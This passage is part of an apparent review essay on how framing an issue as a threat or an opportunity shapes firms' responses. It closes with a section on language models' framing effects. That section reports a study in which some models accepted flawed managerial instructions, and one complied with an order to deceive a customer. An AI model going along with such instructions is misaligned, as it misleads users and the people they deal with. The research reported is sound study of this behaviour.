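The predictions also leave out doing nothing, an option many committees would consider. George and colleagues set it aside partly because inaction may be a gamble under a threat but not under an opportunity. We cannot tell from their account which draft would make the committee more likely to wait.

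They suggest that managers who are unsure whether resources or control is at stake will take both kinds of action at once and keep them separate, often with one action mainly for show. Their example of the difficulty is Sun Microsystems, which lost credibility with other software producers by inviting them to help make its Java programming technology a common standard while selling products that competed with theirs. Sun might have kept its credibility by encouraging them to cooperate on the standard while using contracts to protect its own later sales. The bookkeeping company might similarly announce an ordinary basic version and test charging by the invoice with a few customers.

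### Evidence that the two attributes work differently

A survey of 163 executives fits the distinction fairly well. In *The impact of executives’ perceptions of environmental threats and organizational slack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2016) found that executives who expected losses tended to choose exploratory innovation (trying new products or technologies). Those who saw a threat to their control tended to choose exploitative innovation (improving what the company already has).

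Slack mattered here too. Spare money strengthened both tendencies, while spare capacity already tied up in operations strengthened only the link between threats to control and exploitative innovation. This seems plausible for the bookkeeping company, since it could spend cash on anything, while underused support staff would mostly help improve its current service.

These results do not directly confirm the predictions about conformity, because a product can be new to a company and still be a copy of what its competitors sell. The executives also reported both their perceptions and their strategies, so it is unclear whether the perceptions led to the strategies.

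In *Threat, Opportunity, and Network Interaction in Organizations*, Srivastava (2015) varied the two attributes separately in an experiment with 158 senior leaders of a health care company. The leaders were asked to imagine a reorganization. They listened to a voicemail in which an actor played the chief executive, then read about a conversation with a trusted colleague that explained what the change could mean for them. Srivastava randomly assigned each leader to one of four versions, which combined a possible gain or loss with more or less control. The leaders then listed the people they would discuss the situation with. In a second experiment, Srivastava used the same versions with 129 employees of smaller organizations.

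People chose to talk to more colleagues when they faced a loss than when they faced a gain. When they had little control, people who generally believe that they determine what happens to them contacted more colleagues, while people who believe that outside forces do contacted fewer, so an average across both groups could hide the effect of control altogether.

Srivastava's experiments support treating resources and control as separate, without relying on executives' memories. They still test event effects, because the versions described different prospects. They also concern whom people would consult about their own future, which may have little to do with how a company chooses a strategy.

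### Who takes part

Srivastava's result about losses seems to conflict with the 1987 prediction that fewer people take part when an issue is a threat. Ashmos and colleagues' results from high-ranking executives at 21 defense contractors were closer to that prediction. Top-level executives took part significantly less in issues labeled crises than in issues labeled opportunities. The size of the difference varied with how much the organization usually encouraged participation and information sharing.

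Both findings could be true of the same company. The chief executive may decide how to handle a crisis with two colleagues, while everyone else calls people they trust to find out what is happening. Srivastava found that the tendency to contact more colleagues when facing a loss was stronger among lower-ranking employees, who are also the least likely to be involved in the decision.

Dutton and Jackson predicted in 1987 that a smaller and more senior group would handle threats. The study of defense contractors supports only half of this prediction. If fewer top executives take part, the group may be smaller, but it is not necessarily more senior.

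As in Dutton's 1986 study, the crises probably differed from the other issues in more than their label, for example in the time available for consultation. Ashmos and colleagues advise executives to notice how issues are labeled and to make a special effort to keep information flowing in a crisis. That advice is reasonable whether the label or the lack of time restricts the flow.

### Feasibility and urgency

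Managers deciding whether to act may care less about whether an issue is a threat or an opportunity than about whether their organization can do something about it and how soon it must. Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa compared this feasibility–urgency account with the threat–opportunity one, using data on how firms reacted to the uncertain economy of early 2003. Feasibility and urgency better predicted both what firms intended to do and what they did.

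The two accounts overlap. Firms that saw more of a threat also saw more urgency and less feasibility, while firms that saw more of an opportunity saw the reverse. The link between opportunity and lower urgency conflicts with George and colleagues' view that both labels imply urgency.

A threat may therefore make a company more likely to act by raising urgency and less likely to act by lowering feasibility. Suppose one more point of perceived threat raises urgency by 0.4 points and lowers feasibility by 0.4, and each point of either raises the chance of action by 5 percentage points. The two effects are then +2 and −2 percentage points, so the threat appears to make no difference. A survey that measured urgency and feasibility would show both effects.

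Julian and Ofori-Dankwa also ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The questions from both accounts formed three groups: favorability, urgency and influence. These three factors together predicted responses better than threat and opportunity alone. Favorability and influence closely resemble the resource and control attributes, which suggests that urgency is the main thing the older account was missing.

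The comparison is slightly biased against the threat and opportunity labels, because an executive who says that action is both feasible and urgent has nearly said that the firm will act. We would expect that answer to predict action well even if the executive had decided to act first and found the reasons afterwards.

The result suggests that the last two sentences of each bookkeeping draft may matter more than its label. Both drafts say that the company could release a cheaper version in four months, which bears on feasibility, and both ask for a decision by the end of April, which bears on urgency. Removing the deadline would probably weaken the opportunity draft more, since readers of the threat draft might feel some urgency without it.

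### Executives who see both

Many surveys have asked executives to rate an issue on a scale from threat to opportunity, or have classified it as one or the other. This makes ambivalence hard to detect. An executive who sees both a serious threat and a major opportunity will mark the middle of the scale, and so will one who thinks the issue hardly matters.

Researchers can avoid this by asking for separate positive and negative ratings, P and N. One common measure of ambivalence is:

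ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

The measure is high only when both ratings are high and similar. With ratings from 1 to 7, an executive who gives 6 and 6 scores 6, one who gives 2 and 2 scores 2, and one who gives 6 and 2 scores 0.

Plambeck and Weber (2010), in *When the Glass is Half-Full and Half-Empty*, surveyed 220 German chief executives about the enlargement of the European Union, which opened new markets and brought new competitors. They concluded that ambivalence is common among executives. It was most likely among those whose firms pursued both existing and new businesses, and among those who felt moderately in control of their surroundings. Perhaps executives who feel fully in control see mostly the opportunity, while those who feel helpless see mostly the threat.

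The bookkeeping company, which has only partial control over its situation, is in this middle position.

In *CEO Ambivalence and Responses to Strategic Issues* (2009), Plambeck and Weber proposed that mixed feelings lead executives to search more widely and vigorously for a response and to let more people take part. They surveyed 104 German chief executives twice, first about how they evaluated the European Union's 2004 enlargement and then about what their organizations had done. Organizations with more ambivalent chief executives took broader, more novel and riskier actions.

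This differs from the mixed reading that George and colleagues discuss, in which managers know something is at stake but not whether it is resources or control. A chief executive can be sure the issue concerns revenue and still expect both gains and losses.

If Plambeck and Weber are right, a third version of the bookkeeping paper, calling the launch both a threat and an opportunity, might have the largest effect. Their surveys do not show this, because they measured what executives already thought. An executive can read that an issue has two sides without feeling ambivalent about it.

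### Which came first

The German surveys also show why it is hard to infer a cause from a correlation, even when everyone faces the same event. For example, the chief executive of a manufacturer with both factories and competitors in Poland would have had good reason to see the enlargement as both positive and negative. The company would also have had more to do about it than a firm that sold only in Bavaria. Ambivalence and vigorous action would then be correlated because both came from the company's position.

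Plambeck and Weber asked executives how they interpreted the issue first and what their organizations did later, which at least reduces the influence of hindsight. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) observed that accounts of strategy often describe a neat sequence in which executives perceive their surroundings, analyze their options, act and obtain results. When the results are good, executives get credit for perceiving the threats or opportunities accurately. If the cheaper version sells well, the bookkeeping company's chief executive may sincerely tell a researcher next year that the launch had looked like an opportunity from the start.

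Even a survey in two waves cannot establish that executives interpreted the issue before they decided how to respond. A company already working on a cheaper version might see the rival's launch as an opportunity because its own product was nearly ready. The direction of influence is also uncertain in the hospital studies. A team that shares information freely may help its chief executive see issues as controllable, but an executive who sees them that way may also be more inclined to build such a team.

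When one person answers all the questions, the answers can correlate for reasons that have nothing to do with the company. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, and some are cheerful about everything. If one such habit accounts for 30 percent of the variation in each of two answers, the answers will correlate at .30 even if the things they describe are unrelated.

Statistical controls can account only for differences that researchers have thought of and measured, such as a firm's size or recent performance. To deal with other differences, researchers need to assign which executives see an issue labeled as a threat and which see it labeled as an opportunity. *CEO Temporal Ambivalence*, which concerns mixed feelings about the present and the future, combined a survey of 133 chief executives of small and medium-sized British technology firms, using several waves and sources of data,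 with an online experiment with 346 executives. A study of threats and opportunities could similarly record what companies did after a real event, then give similar executives a description of it in which only the label varied.

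## Newspapers facing the internet, and the later replication

The surveys link what executives thought to what their organizations later did, but they show little of the steps in between. For *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard, studied those steps at eight newspapers, belonging to four companies, that were deciding what to do about the internet. He did 62 interviews, read internal documents and observed meetings.

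Management researchers call a development like the internet a discontinuous change. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a research digest from the business school ESCP, describes it as change that challenges basic assumptions and brings new ways of creating and capturing value, such as digital photography or online bookselling. Newspapers had assumed that people advertising a job or a used car would pay for space next to the news, but a website could carry the same advertisements without employing reporters.

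### Threat moved the money but not the habits

Gilbert divided inertia, an organization's failure to adapt, into two kinds. Resource rigidity is a failure to change where money, staff and attention go. Routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use those resources. A newspaper that spends nothing on its website shows resource rigidity. If it hires 20 people for the website and has them copy the print edition onto it every night, it has overcome resource rigidity but not routine rigidity.

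Staff at the newspapers often pitched online publishing as an opportunity for growth, and many of those proposals stalled. The proposals of 1997 and 1998 stressed the threat to the newspaper, and funding followed. According to ESCP's summary of the conclusion, seeing a discontinuous change as a threat was both necessary and sufficient for overcoming resource rigidity, meaning that managers moved money when, and only when, they saw a threat.

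One possible reason is that a new business looks small beside an established one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a website would cost $2 million and bring in $1 million of new revenue. As a growth project, it loses money. But if the website would also keep $3 million of classified advertising from going to an online rival, its total benefit is $4 million. Managers proposing the website for growth could easily leave out that $3 million, while managers responding to a threat would probably start with it. The later proposals may have succeeded because they included this larger benefit, and a growth proposal that included the same $4 million might have done just as well.

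The sense of threat also made the newspapers' routines more rigid. Senior managers centralized authority, and the newspapers experimented less and became more attached to print. This is close to what the 1981 threat-rigidity thesis predicts, except that the newspapers were also spending freely. The three changes could reinforce one another. A publisher who has spent a career in print and takes charge of the website will probably want it to look like a newspaper, and without experiments nobody will find out whether readers would prefer something else.

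The bookkeeping company could respond in the same way. After reading the threat draft, its committee might approve $300,000 within a week for a cheaper version. It might then put the head of product in charge, require the new version to have every feature of the $50 service, and have the same sales staff sell it through the same long telephone calls. A researcher who looked only at the budget would call this response bold and miss that the sales staff were working as before.

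Gilbert's distinction offers a way to reconcile prospect theory with the threat-rigidity thesis. A year later, George and colleagues proposed a different one, which traced bold and rigid responses to two kinds of loss. Gilbert traced both responses to the same perception of threat, so what researchers find depends on whether they measure spending or working practices. Dutton and Jackson's prediction that threats lead to larger responses could then be right about budgets, even where the money funds existing practices.

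However, money and control may be linked for a more ordinary reason. A department head can often approve a $20,000 experiment, but a $2 million venture goes to the publisher, who will want regular reports and few surprises. Authority would then move upward because the budget had grown, whether or not anyone felt threatened. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find newspapers that spent just as heavily on the internet without feeling threatened by it.

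### Putting the opportunity in a separate venture

Gilbert's remedy was to set up the online business as a separate venture. The parent organization can continue to see the internet as a threat, so it keeps funding the venture. The people running the venture already have that funding, so they can treat the internet as an opportunity and experiment.

Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed one newspaper organization's response to digital publishing over time and at several levels. He concluded that the threat and opportunity readings can coexist in a firm that creates distinct units, because there is then less need to reconcile them within any one unit.

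Here one group can see the internet as a threat while another sees it as an opportunity, whereas Plambeck and Weber measured ambivalence in which one chief executive holds both views. Someone senior still has to deal with both, for example when the people running the venture want to give away advertisements that the print edition sells.

People in a separate venture may see the internet as an opportunity without being persuaded. If a print manager offers an employer a cheap online job listing, the newspaper may lose an expensive printed one. A venture manager has no print revenue to protect, so the same listing is pure gain. Separation therefore changes what managers stand to lose, so at least part of the change in how they see the internet is an event effect. A company should not expect the same result if it leaves the website under print managers and only tells them to think of it as an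 opportunity.

The bookkeeping company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each time a customer switches from the $50 service to a new $30 version, the head of product loses $20 a month, which is a reason not to make the new version attractive. A separate team with its own budget and sales target gains $30 a month from the same customer, so it has a reason to encourage the switch. The company as a whole still loses $20 a month unless the customer would otherwise have left.

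The effect of separation by itself is harder to judge. Publishers who were willing to give up control of the website may already have been readier to experiment, and their newspapers might have done well under either structure.

### Whether the wording released the money

The newspapers are weak evidence that rewriting a proposal to stress the threat will get it funded, mainly because the danger itself grew as the wording shifted from growth to threat. By 1997 and 1998, more people were using the internet than a few years earlier, and more online businesses were competing for newspapers' advertisers. Suppose the growing danger raised the chance of funding from 20 to 60 percent and the wording made no difference. Most of the early growth proposals would still have stalled, and most of the later threat proposals would still have succeeded.

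Approvers may also have influenced drafters. If publishers had started asking anxious questions about the internet in 1996, their staff would have written the next year's proposals to address those worries. Practice may have helped too, since someone whose proposal stalls one year can return with better figures the next.

The most informative cases are newspapers that faced a real danger but whose managers did not see it as a threat. At one such newspaper in Gilbert's study, managers saw the internet as an opportunity and still raised online spending by 200 percent. That should not have happened if managers must feel threatened before they spend more.

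A percentage increase can be misleading when the starting amount is small. A 200 percent rise means that spending tripled, but a newspaper that goes from one online employee to three has also tripled its online staff, without making much of a commitment. One that goes from 20 to 40 has grown its online staff by only 100 percent but added ten times as many people. Comparing online spending as a share of each newspaper's total budget would be more useful. Even so, a single exception casts doubt on a claim that something is necessary, and one newspaper in eight is not a negligible share.

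Gilbert chose his newspapers as extreme cases. This is a sensible way to discover how a process works, because the contrasts are easier to see, but it can make a relationship look stronger than it is in the industry as a whole. Suppose that differences in perceived threat explain 9 percent of the variation in online spending across all newspapers. A researcher then studies only newspapers that are 1.5 standard deviations above or below the average in perceived threat, in equal numbers. Perceived threat varies 2.25 times as much among these newspapers (1.5 squared) as across the industry, while the other influences on spending vary as much as before. The share of the variation that threat explains becomes:

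share = (0.09 × 2.25) / (0.09 × 2.25 + 0.91) = 0.18

The relationship looks twice as strong, although the newspapers' behavior has not changed. With only a handful of cases, chance could easily make it look even stronger.

The eight newspapers also provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones would, because they belonged to four companies. If a head office circulated an alarming report about the internet and released money for websites in the same month, each of its newspapers would show a sense of threat followed by spending, so four such decisions could produce the whole pattern. But when newspapers with the same owner respond differently, comparing them is useful because the owner's wealth and general strategy cannot explain the difference.

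Hindsight may have biased the interviews, but Gilbert's documents and observations can show what people wrote and said before they knew the result. Researchers still can't tell from them what would have happened if the same proposal had been given the other label at the same time.

### The replication in book retailing and mobile telecoms

Researchers seldom try to replicate studies based on interviews and documents. FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of Gilbert's study and records the outcome as "mixed". König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, used long-term data on companies in German book retailing and European mobile telecommunications. A doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive framing and incumbent inertia in response to technological discontinuities*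 (2009), had already applied Gilbert's study to German booksellers facing online competition.

König and colleagues first checked whether Gilbert's theory held in a new setting and found important anomalies. A single scale running from threat to opportunity could not coherently explain what the companies did. The researchers then split managers' perception of an issue into two dimensions, whether they expected a gain or a loss and how much control they thought they had, and developed a revised theory from the cases. Earlier measurement studies had found two similar dimensions behind the labels.

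Their conclusions about resource rigidity depend on the combination:

| | Low perceived control | Moderate perceived control | Strong perceived control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers expect an imminent loss | Resources stay where they are | Resources move | Resources stay where they are |
| Managers expect a gain | Not established | Not established | Resources move, at least if the issue seems particularly relevant |

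This contradicts Gilbert's conclusion that a sense of threat is both necessary and sufficient to free resources. Resources also moved when managers expected an important gain and felt in control, and they did not move when managers expected a loss but felt they had either too little control or a great deal of it.

An issue that fully fits Dutton and Jackson's definition of a threat, with both a likely loss and low control, belongs in the table's top left cell, where resources do not move. The clearest opportunity belongs in the bottom right, where they can move. Gilbert's study is usually summarized as showing that threats release money and opportunities do not. König and colleagues would predict close to the reverse for issues that fully fit the 1987 definitions.

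Both studies' findings could still hold for the companies they examined. A proposal for a newspaper website describes something the newspaper could do, so even an alarming proposal implies that managers have some control. The successful proposals of 1997 and 1998 may have described both an imminent loss and a way to limit it. That would put them in the top middle cell, where König and colleagues also found that resources move.

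### Why moderate control might matter

A hypothetical bookseller shows why managers who expect a loss might spend more when they have some control over it than when they have a lot. The bookseller expects to lose €10 million in sales to online shops, and a website would cost €1 million. If its managers think the website would save only 5 percent of those sales, they would be spending €1 million to keep €500,000 in sales. If they think it would save 40 percent, they would keep €4 million, which makes the website far more attractive. If they are sure that loyal customers and good locations will protect them anyway, they may see no reason to build one. This is one possible explanation, and it assumes that managers weigh the likely results fairly calmly. The same pattern could also have psychological causes, if managers who feel helpless avoid the subject and confident ones become complacent.

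Such a pattern would be easy to miss in a survey. Suppose that companies expecting a loss raise their spending by 10 percent when control is low, 40 percent when it is moderate and 10 percent when it is high. A straight line fitted through these three points is flat, so a researcher would report that control made no difference. Comparing only extreme cases would give the same misleading answer. The survey would need to allow for a curve, for example by including the square of perceived control:

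change in spending = a + b × control + c × control²

If c is negative and the peak lies within the range of control that managers report, spending rises and then falls as control increases.

Plambeck and Weber had already linked moderate control to ambivalence, and ambivalence to broader and riskier action. Some managers whom König and colleagues describe as expecting a loss and having moderate control might also have seen possible gains. If so, it is unclear whether resources moved because these managers expected a loss or because they were ambivalent.

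### A different account of routines

König and colleagues also revised Gilbert's account of routine rigidity. Gilbert had found that a sense of threat frees resources but makes routines more rigid. König and colleagues found that expecting a loss and feeling little control can make routines more rigid by worsening resource rigidity. For example, a bookseller that puts no money into online sales cannot hire people who know how to sell online or give its own staff time to learn, so it keeps working as before.

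The two accounts imply different advice. A company with plenty of money but few new ideas, which seems to describe Gilbert's newspapers, needs to change who makes decisions and how people work. If a company has no money for anything new, telling staff to experiment will not achieve much. Either problem could leave working practices unchanged, but the company's budget would give a good indication of which one it has.

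König and colleagues agreed with Gilbert that separate ventures help, and added a reason. They concluded that people in a separate unit develop their own identity, which leads them to see gains and feel in control. ESCP describes a spirit of autonomy and freedom that encourages experiments. If identity matters this much, giving the website its own line in the accounts will not be enough. People in the venture would have to think of themselves as running an online business rather than as the newspaper's internet department.

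The revised theory fits the evidence better than Gilbert's, partly because König and colleagues developed it from the companies in their own study, after the simpler theory had failed there. With two kinds of expectation, several levels of control and a further condition about relevance, it can also fit many more patterns than a theory with a single scale. The next step would be to write down its predictions for companies in another industry before looking at what they did. Until someone does this, the evidence that a single scale is too simple is stronger than the evidence for any one cell of the table.

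ESCP nevertheless advises managers to shape how people in their organization see a discontinuous change by describing it as a loss or a gain, while also managing how much control people feel they have. This advice goes further than the study, which observed managers' perceptions but did not vary the wording they were given. A manager's sense of control may come from the company's cash, skills and market share, which wording cannot change.

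The theory gives the bookkeeping company's drafter another reason to care about the sentence saying that the company could release a cheaper version in four months. In the threat draft, that sentence may give the committee a moderate sense of control. Without it, the committee would read about a loss with no obvious way to reduce it and might leave the budget alone, even though the draft still called the issue a threat.

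### Threatened carburetor makers that innovated

Gilbert and König and colleagues both studied how companies adopt something new, but a threatened company can also improve what it already sells. Until the 1980s, when electronic fuel injection began to replace it, most cars used a carburetor, a mechanical device that mixes fuel with air. Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, examined all carburetor makers over twenty years. They argued that the makers were rational, active and innovative, contrary to the usual account that established firms cling to a doomed technology. The makers' efforts produced what Furr and Snow call a "last gasp", an unexpected burst of improvement in the old technology.

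Furr and Snow's later article, *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* (2024), divides the responses into three strategies. A firm can extend the old technology by improving it, bridge to the new one by building a hybrid of the two, or retreat to a part of the market where the old technology still has an advantage. Among carburetor makers between 1979 and 1992, these strategies improved products, delayed the switch to fuel injection and helped many firms survive.

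INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption* reports that improvements to carburetors slowed the adoption of fuel injection by about 25 percent, or one year, and that about 18 percent of car models kept their carburetors for an extra year. The firms that concentrated on carburetors improved them faster than before fuel injection appeared, but ended up selling to a smaller, more specialized group of customers. Firms that built hybrids improved their ordinary carburetors more slowly, but their hybrids performed better, and the firms were more likely to survive and to switch successfully to fuel injection.

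The hybrids seem to have helped partly because firms learned from them. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that firms used what they learned about the new technology to improve the old one, and that those that built better hybrids later made better products in the new technology.

This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's advice to keep the new business apart from the old one. The reason may be that a carburetor and a fuel injector do the same job for the same customer, a car manufacturer, so knowledge of one helps in making the other. A newspaper's website could have quite different customers, prices and competitors, and print habits might do more harm than good there. The bookkeeping company is probably closer to the carburetor makers, since its cheaper version would do the same work as its current service. It may lose useful knowledge if it separates the two teams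 completely. However, the most capable firms may have been the ones that chose to build hybrids, which weakens the comparison between hybrids and other products.

The evidence from the carburetor makers counts most clearly against the broad claim that threatened firms stop innovating. It counts less clearly against the claim that their routines become rigid. A firm that spends money on a better carburetor has changed where its resources go, but it may be relying on the same engineers, methods and customers as before. Gilbert could accept that the firm was innovative and still call its routines rigid. Building a hybrid is harder to reconcile with routine rigidity, because the firm has to learn how electronic controls work.

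Furr and Snow's study also concerns the effect of the threat itself rather than the word "threat", because it compared what firms did as fuel injection spread. Some executives at these firms may have called fuel injection a threat, and others an opportunity to sell a more expensive product.

Even the burst of improvement may owe less to urgent effort than it appears to. According to a summary by the management scholar Rita McGrath, a 2008 article by Snow attributed such last gasps in several industries, including typesetting and bicycle frames, to two causes that managers tend to overlook. Makers of old technologies borrow innovations developed for new ones, as carburetor makers did. Old technologies also tend to be displaced first in the markets where they perform worst, which raises their average performance even if no product improves.

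The bookkeeping company could mistake the effect of this second cause for success. Suppose 6,000 of its 10,000 customers value its telephone support and rate the service 9 out of 10, and the other 4,000 care mainly about price and rate it 6. The average rating is 7.8. If half of the price-conscious customers leave for the $30 rival, the average rises to 8.25, although the company has lost a fifth of its customers without improving anything. McGrath warns that managers of older technologies are highly likely to mistake such gains for long-term health. She gives the example of large steel mills, whose performance improved as smaller competitors took over the low end of the market, until the whole industry had to restructure.

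## How language models respond to the wording of an issue

The managers in these studies read about an issue before deciding what to do. A language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) also has to read about an issue before drafting a paper on it. If the bookkeeping company asks a model to prepare the committee's paper, the company will probably supply the sales team's emails and last month's figures, and someone may already have called the launch a threat in one of those emails. The model could repeat the word, drop it or replace it. The word could also change what the model recommends, even if it never appears in the paper.

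### Equal odds, different advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when only the description of the odds changes. They prepared 240 scenarios about health care, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a person is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that the investment will not lead to one. A neutral version puts the probability of a positive outcome at 60 percent. Because the neutral version also mentions only the good result, the researchers focused on comparing gains with losses. Each scenario appeared in all three versions at four probabilities, which made 2,880 prompts.

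Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each prompt: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of comparisons, ranging from 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent of comparisons. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

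In at least 92 percent of the 2,153 changes, the loss wording made the advice more cautious. The answer went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording in 1,301 cases, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking when people choose between a sure loss and a gamble. The prompts instead described one risky action, and the loss wording drew attention to its chance of failing. This is more like calling Plan B a threat than calling the rival's launch a threat.

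Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues ran three of the models repeatedly on reworded, more conversational prompts. Answers disagreed in 7.1 percent of comparisons within the same version and 34.3 percent of comparisons between the gain and loss versions. When every prompt stated both probabilities, the rate of changes between versions fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level of the random variation. Telling the models to ignore positive or negative phrasing lowered the rate only to 22.8 percent.

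A company that asks a model to compare Plan A and Plan B could use this result by giving the chance of failure along with the chance of success. This would not work for a label such as "threat", which does not state a probability and so has no opposite probability to add. The scenarios also concerned personal decisions, and someone risking two-fifths of their savings may deserve more cautious advice than a company choosing between two products.

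Other changes in wording can have much larger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted. One option received 4.3 percent of the answers in the version that emphasized individual risk and 68.8 percent in the more cooperative version. Neither version was about a business issue, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model will respond the same way to logically equivalent wordings.

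### Prospect theory in models' choices

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) came closer to the language of threats and opportunities. Payne gave five models (GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning) a series of decisions with three options each. The safe option gave half a point for certain, the second a 50% chance of one point, and the third a 25% chance of two points, so all three had the same average result. Each model answered each version 25 times.

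| Scenario | Chose a risky option, loss version | Chose a risky option, gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Company merger | 34% | 38% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |
| Championship game | 92% | 11% |
| Naval crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Trade restrictions | 12% | 18% |

Payne concluded that prospect theory often predicts what models choose, but that the subject of the scenario makes a big difference. The merger scenario, in which the model plays a chief executive, is the closest to an executive paper. On average, the models' choices in that scenario barely differed between the two versions. GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 took significantly less risk in the loss version, while the other three models showed no significant difference. None of the models ever chose the riskiest merger option.

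The championship result is the most dramatic but probably the least informative about wording, because the two versions describe different games. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and a certain half-point lead is enough to win, so a coach who wants the title should take it. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and gains nothing from a safe option that only stops the gap from widening. The difference in the models' responses is therefore an event effect.

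Payne's international scenarios are better evidence, because both versions describe the same act by a foreign state and offer almost the same options. In one version of the naval crisis, the nation's sovereignty is "under direct threat"; in the other, the nation has "an opportunity to strengthen" its position. The models took more risk with the threat version. In the trade scenario, which has the same contrast but a commercial subject, they took slightly less risk with the threat version, though the difference was significant only for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

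None of these scenarios isolates the effect of the label. The threat version of the naval scenario adds the factual claim that the country may lose its waters permanently. The background shared by both versions of the trade scenario describes the restrictions as a threat to existing agreements, so even the "opportunity" version includes a threat. Both versions of the merger scenario call the merger an opportunity.

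When Payne ran the border dispute in French, the gap between the loss and gain versions shrank from 42 percentage points to 15. The gap disappeared when GPT-4o and o3 received the problem in mathematical notation. However, in the answers that Payne quotes, o3 used a linear value function, which by definition treats options with equal averages as equally good. The mathematical version may therefore have removed the story and also any basis for preferring one level of risk over another.

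### Ambiguous tasks and flawed instructions

Executive papers seldom state the odds, and the people who request them may be unclear about what they want. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested whether four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) could find the ambiguities in 30 managerial scenarios written for the study. Each scenario contained three of four kinds of ambiguity: missing context, vague terms, conflicting goals or policies, and sentences with more than one reading.

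The models scored between 83 percent (DeepSeek) and 96 percent (Gemini). These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that guessed would only have to pick which of the four kinds to leave out. It would get all three right a quarter of the time and two out of three otherwise:

expected score = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75

Gemini still did far better than guessing, but DeepSeek's score was only a third of the way from chance to perfect. The models also had definitions and examples of each kind, which a busy manager is unlikely to supply.

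Management experts then answered Gemini's questions about the ambiguities, and Gemini made a decision on each task with three, one or none of the ambiguities remaining. Claude scored the decisions. Gemini's average score for respecting the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5 as ambiguities were removed. Its score for how easily a manager could act on the advice did not change significantly, so the advice seemed equally practical whether it rested on the experts' answers or on Gemini's own assumptions. A committee therefore could not tell from a paper's confident tone how much its drafter had guessed.

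One scenario is about an AI companion to which users are becoming emotionally attached. Ozturk Birim and colleagues say that once the experts had resolved the ambiguities, Gemini treated the decision as a strategic opportunity instead of proposing tentative defensive measures. This doesn't show that clarity leads models toward the opportunity label, because the experts had also changed the facts by telling Gemini that regulators would restrict addictive designs and that users' health came before retention. Gemini recommended limits and warnings for users both times.

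The study also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user says even when it is wrong. The researchers put a flawed instruction into three scenarios, one for each type of flaw:

| Flaw in the instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that does not fit the strategy | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
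| A mathematically impossible target | Weakly challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| An order to deceive a customer | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The table has only one scenario per flaw, so it can't show how often any of these models goes along with a flaw. It does suggest that models are more likely to overlook a subtle flaw than a blatant one, and a one-sided label is subtler than anything in the table. If the chief executive writes "draft a paper on the threat from this launch", the instruction contains no false statement or impossible target. A model that reliably challenges errors may still accept the word "threat", because the launch is a threat as well as an opportunity. Ozturk Birim and colleagues did not vary the words "threat" and "opportunity".

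A model might also give the same advice whatever is in the request. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, examined seven common tensions in business strategy. The models mostly favored differentiation over competing as a commodity, using AI to assist workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term, even when details of the company varied. Levina compares the models to junior consultants who repeat what is popular.

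Such a model might advise the bookkeeping company to emphasize its telephone support rather than release a cheaper version, whether the notes said "threat" or "opportunity". It would show no label effect, but that would not be a strength if it gave the same advice after 600 cancellations as after 200. A good drafter should respond to the figures and not to the label, so researchers need to vary both when they test a model.

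### Whether summaries keep the meaning and tone of their source

Companies often ask models to summarize documents without asking for advice. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether summarizing changes the conclusion a reader would draw. They used about 600 documents from large US companies. Half were management's explanations of results from quarterly filings, and half were transcripts of calls with investors. Two other models read each document and its summary and judged whether the outlook for an investor was bearish, neutral or bullish.

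Simple summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, about 4 percent as long as the originals, changed the judgment for 31.5 percent of the filings and 24.9 percent of the calls. When the readers saw the same original again, their judgments changed for only 7.0 percent of the filings and 5.7 percent of the calls. All four summarizing models that Lee and colleagues compared changed judgments at more than twice the rate of rereading. Some moved judgments toward bearish and others toward bullish, so a company that replaces one model with another could make its papers more pessimistic without intending to.

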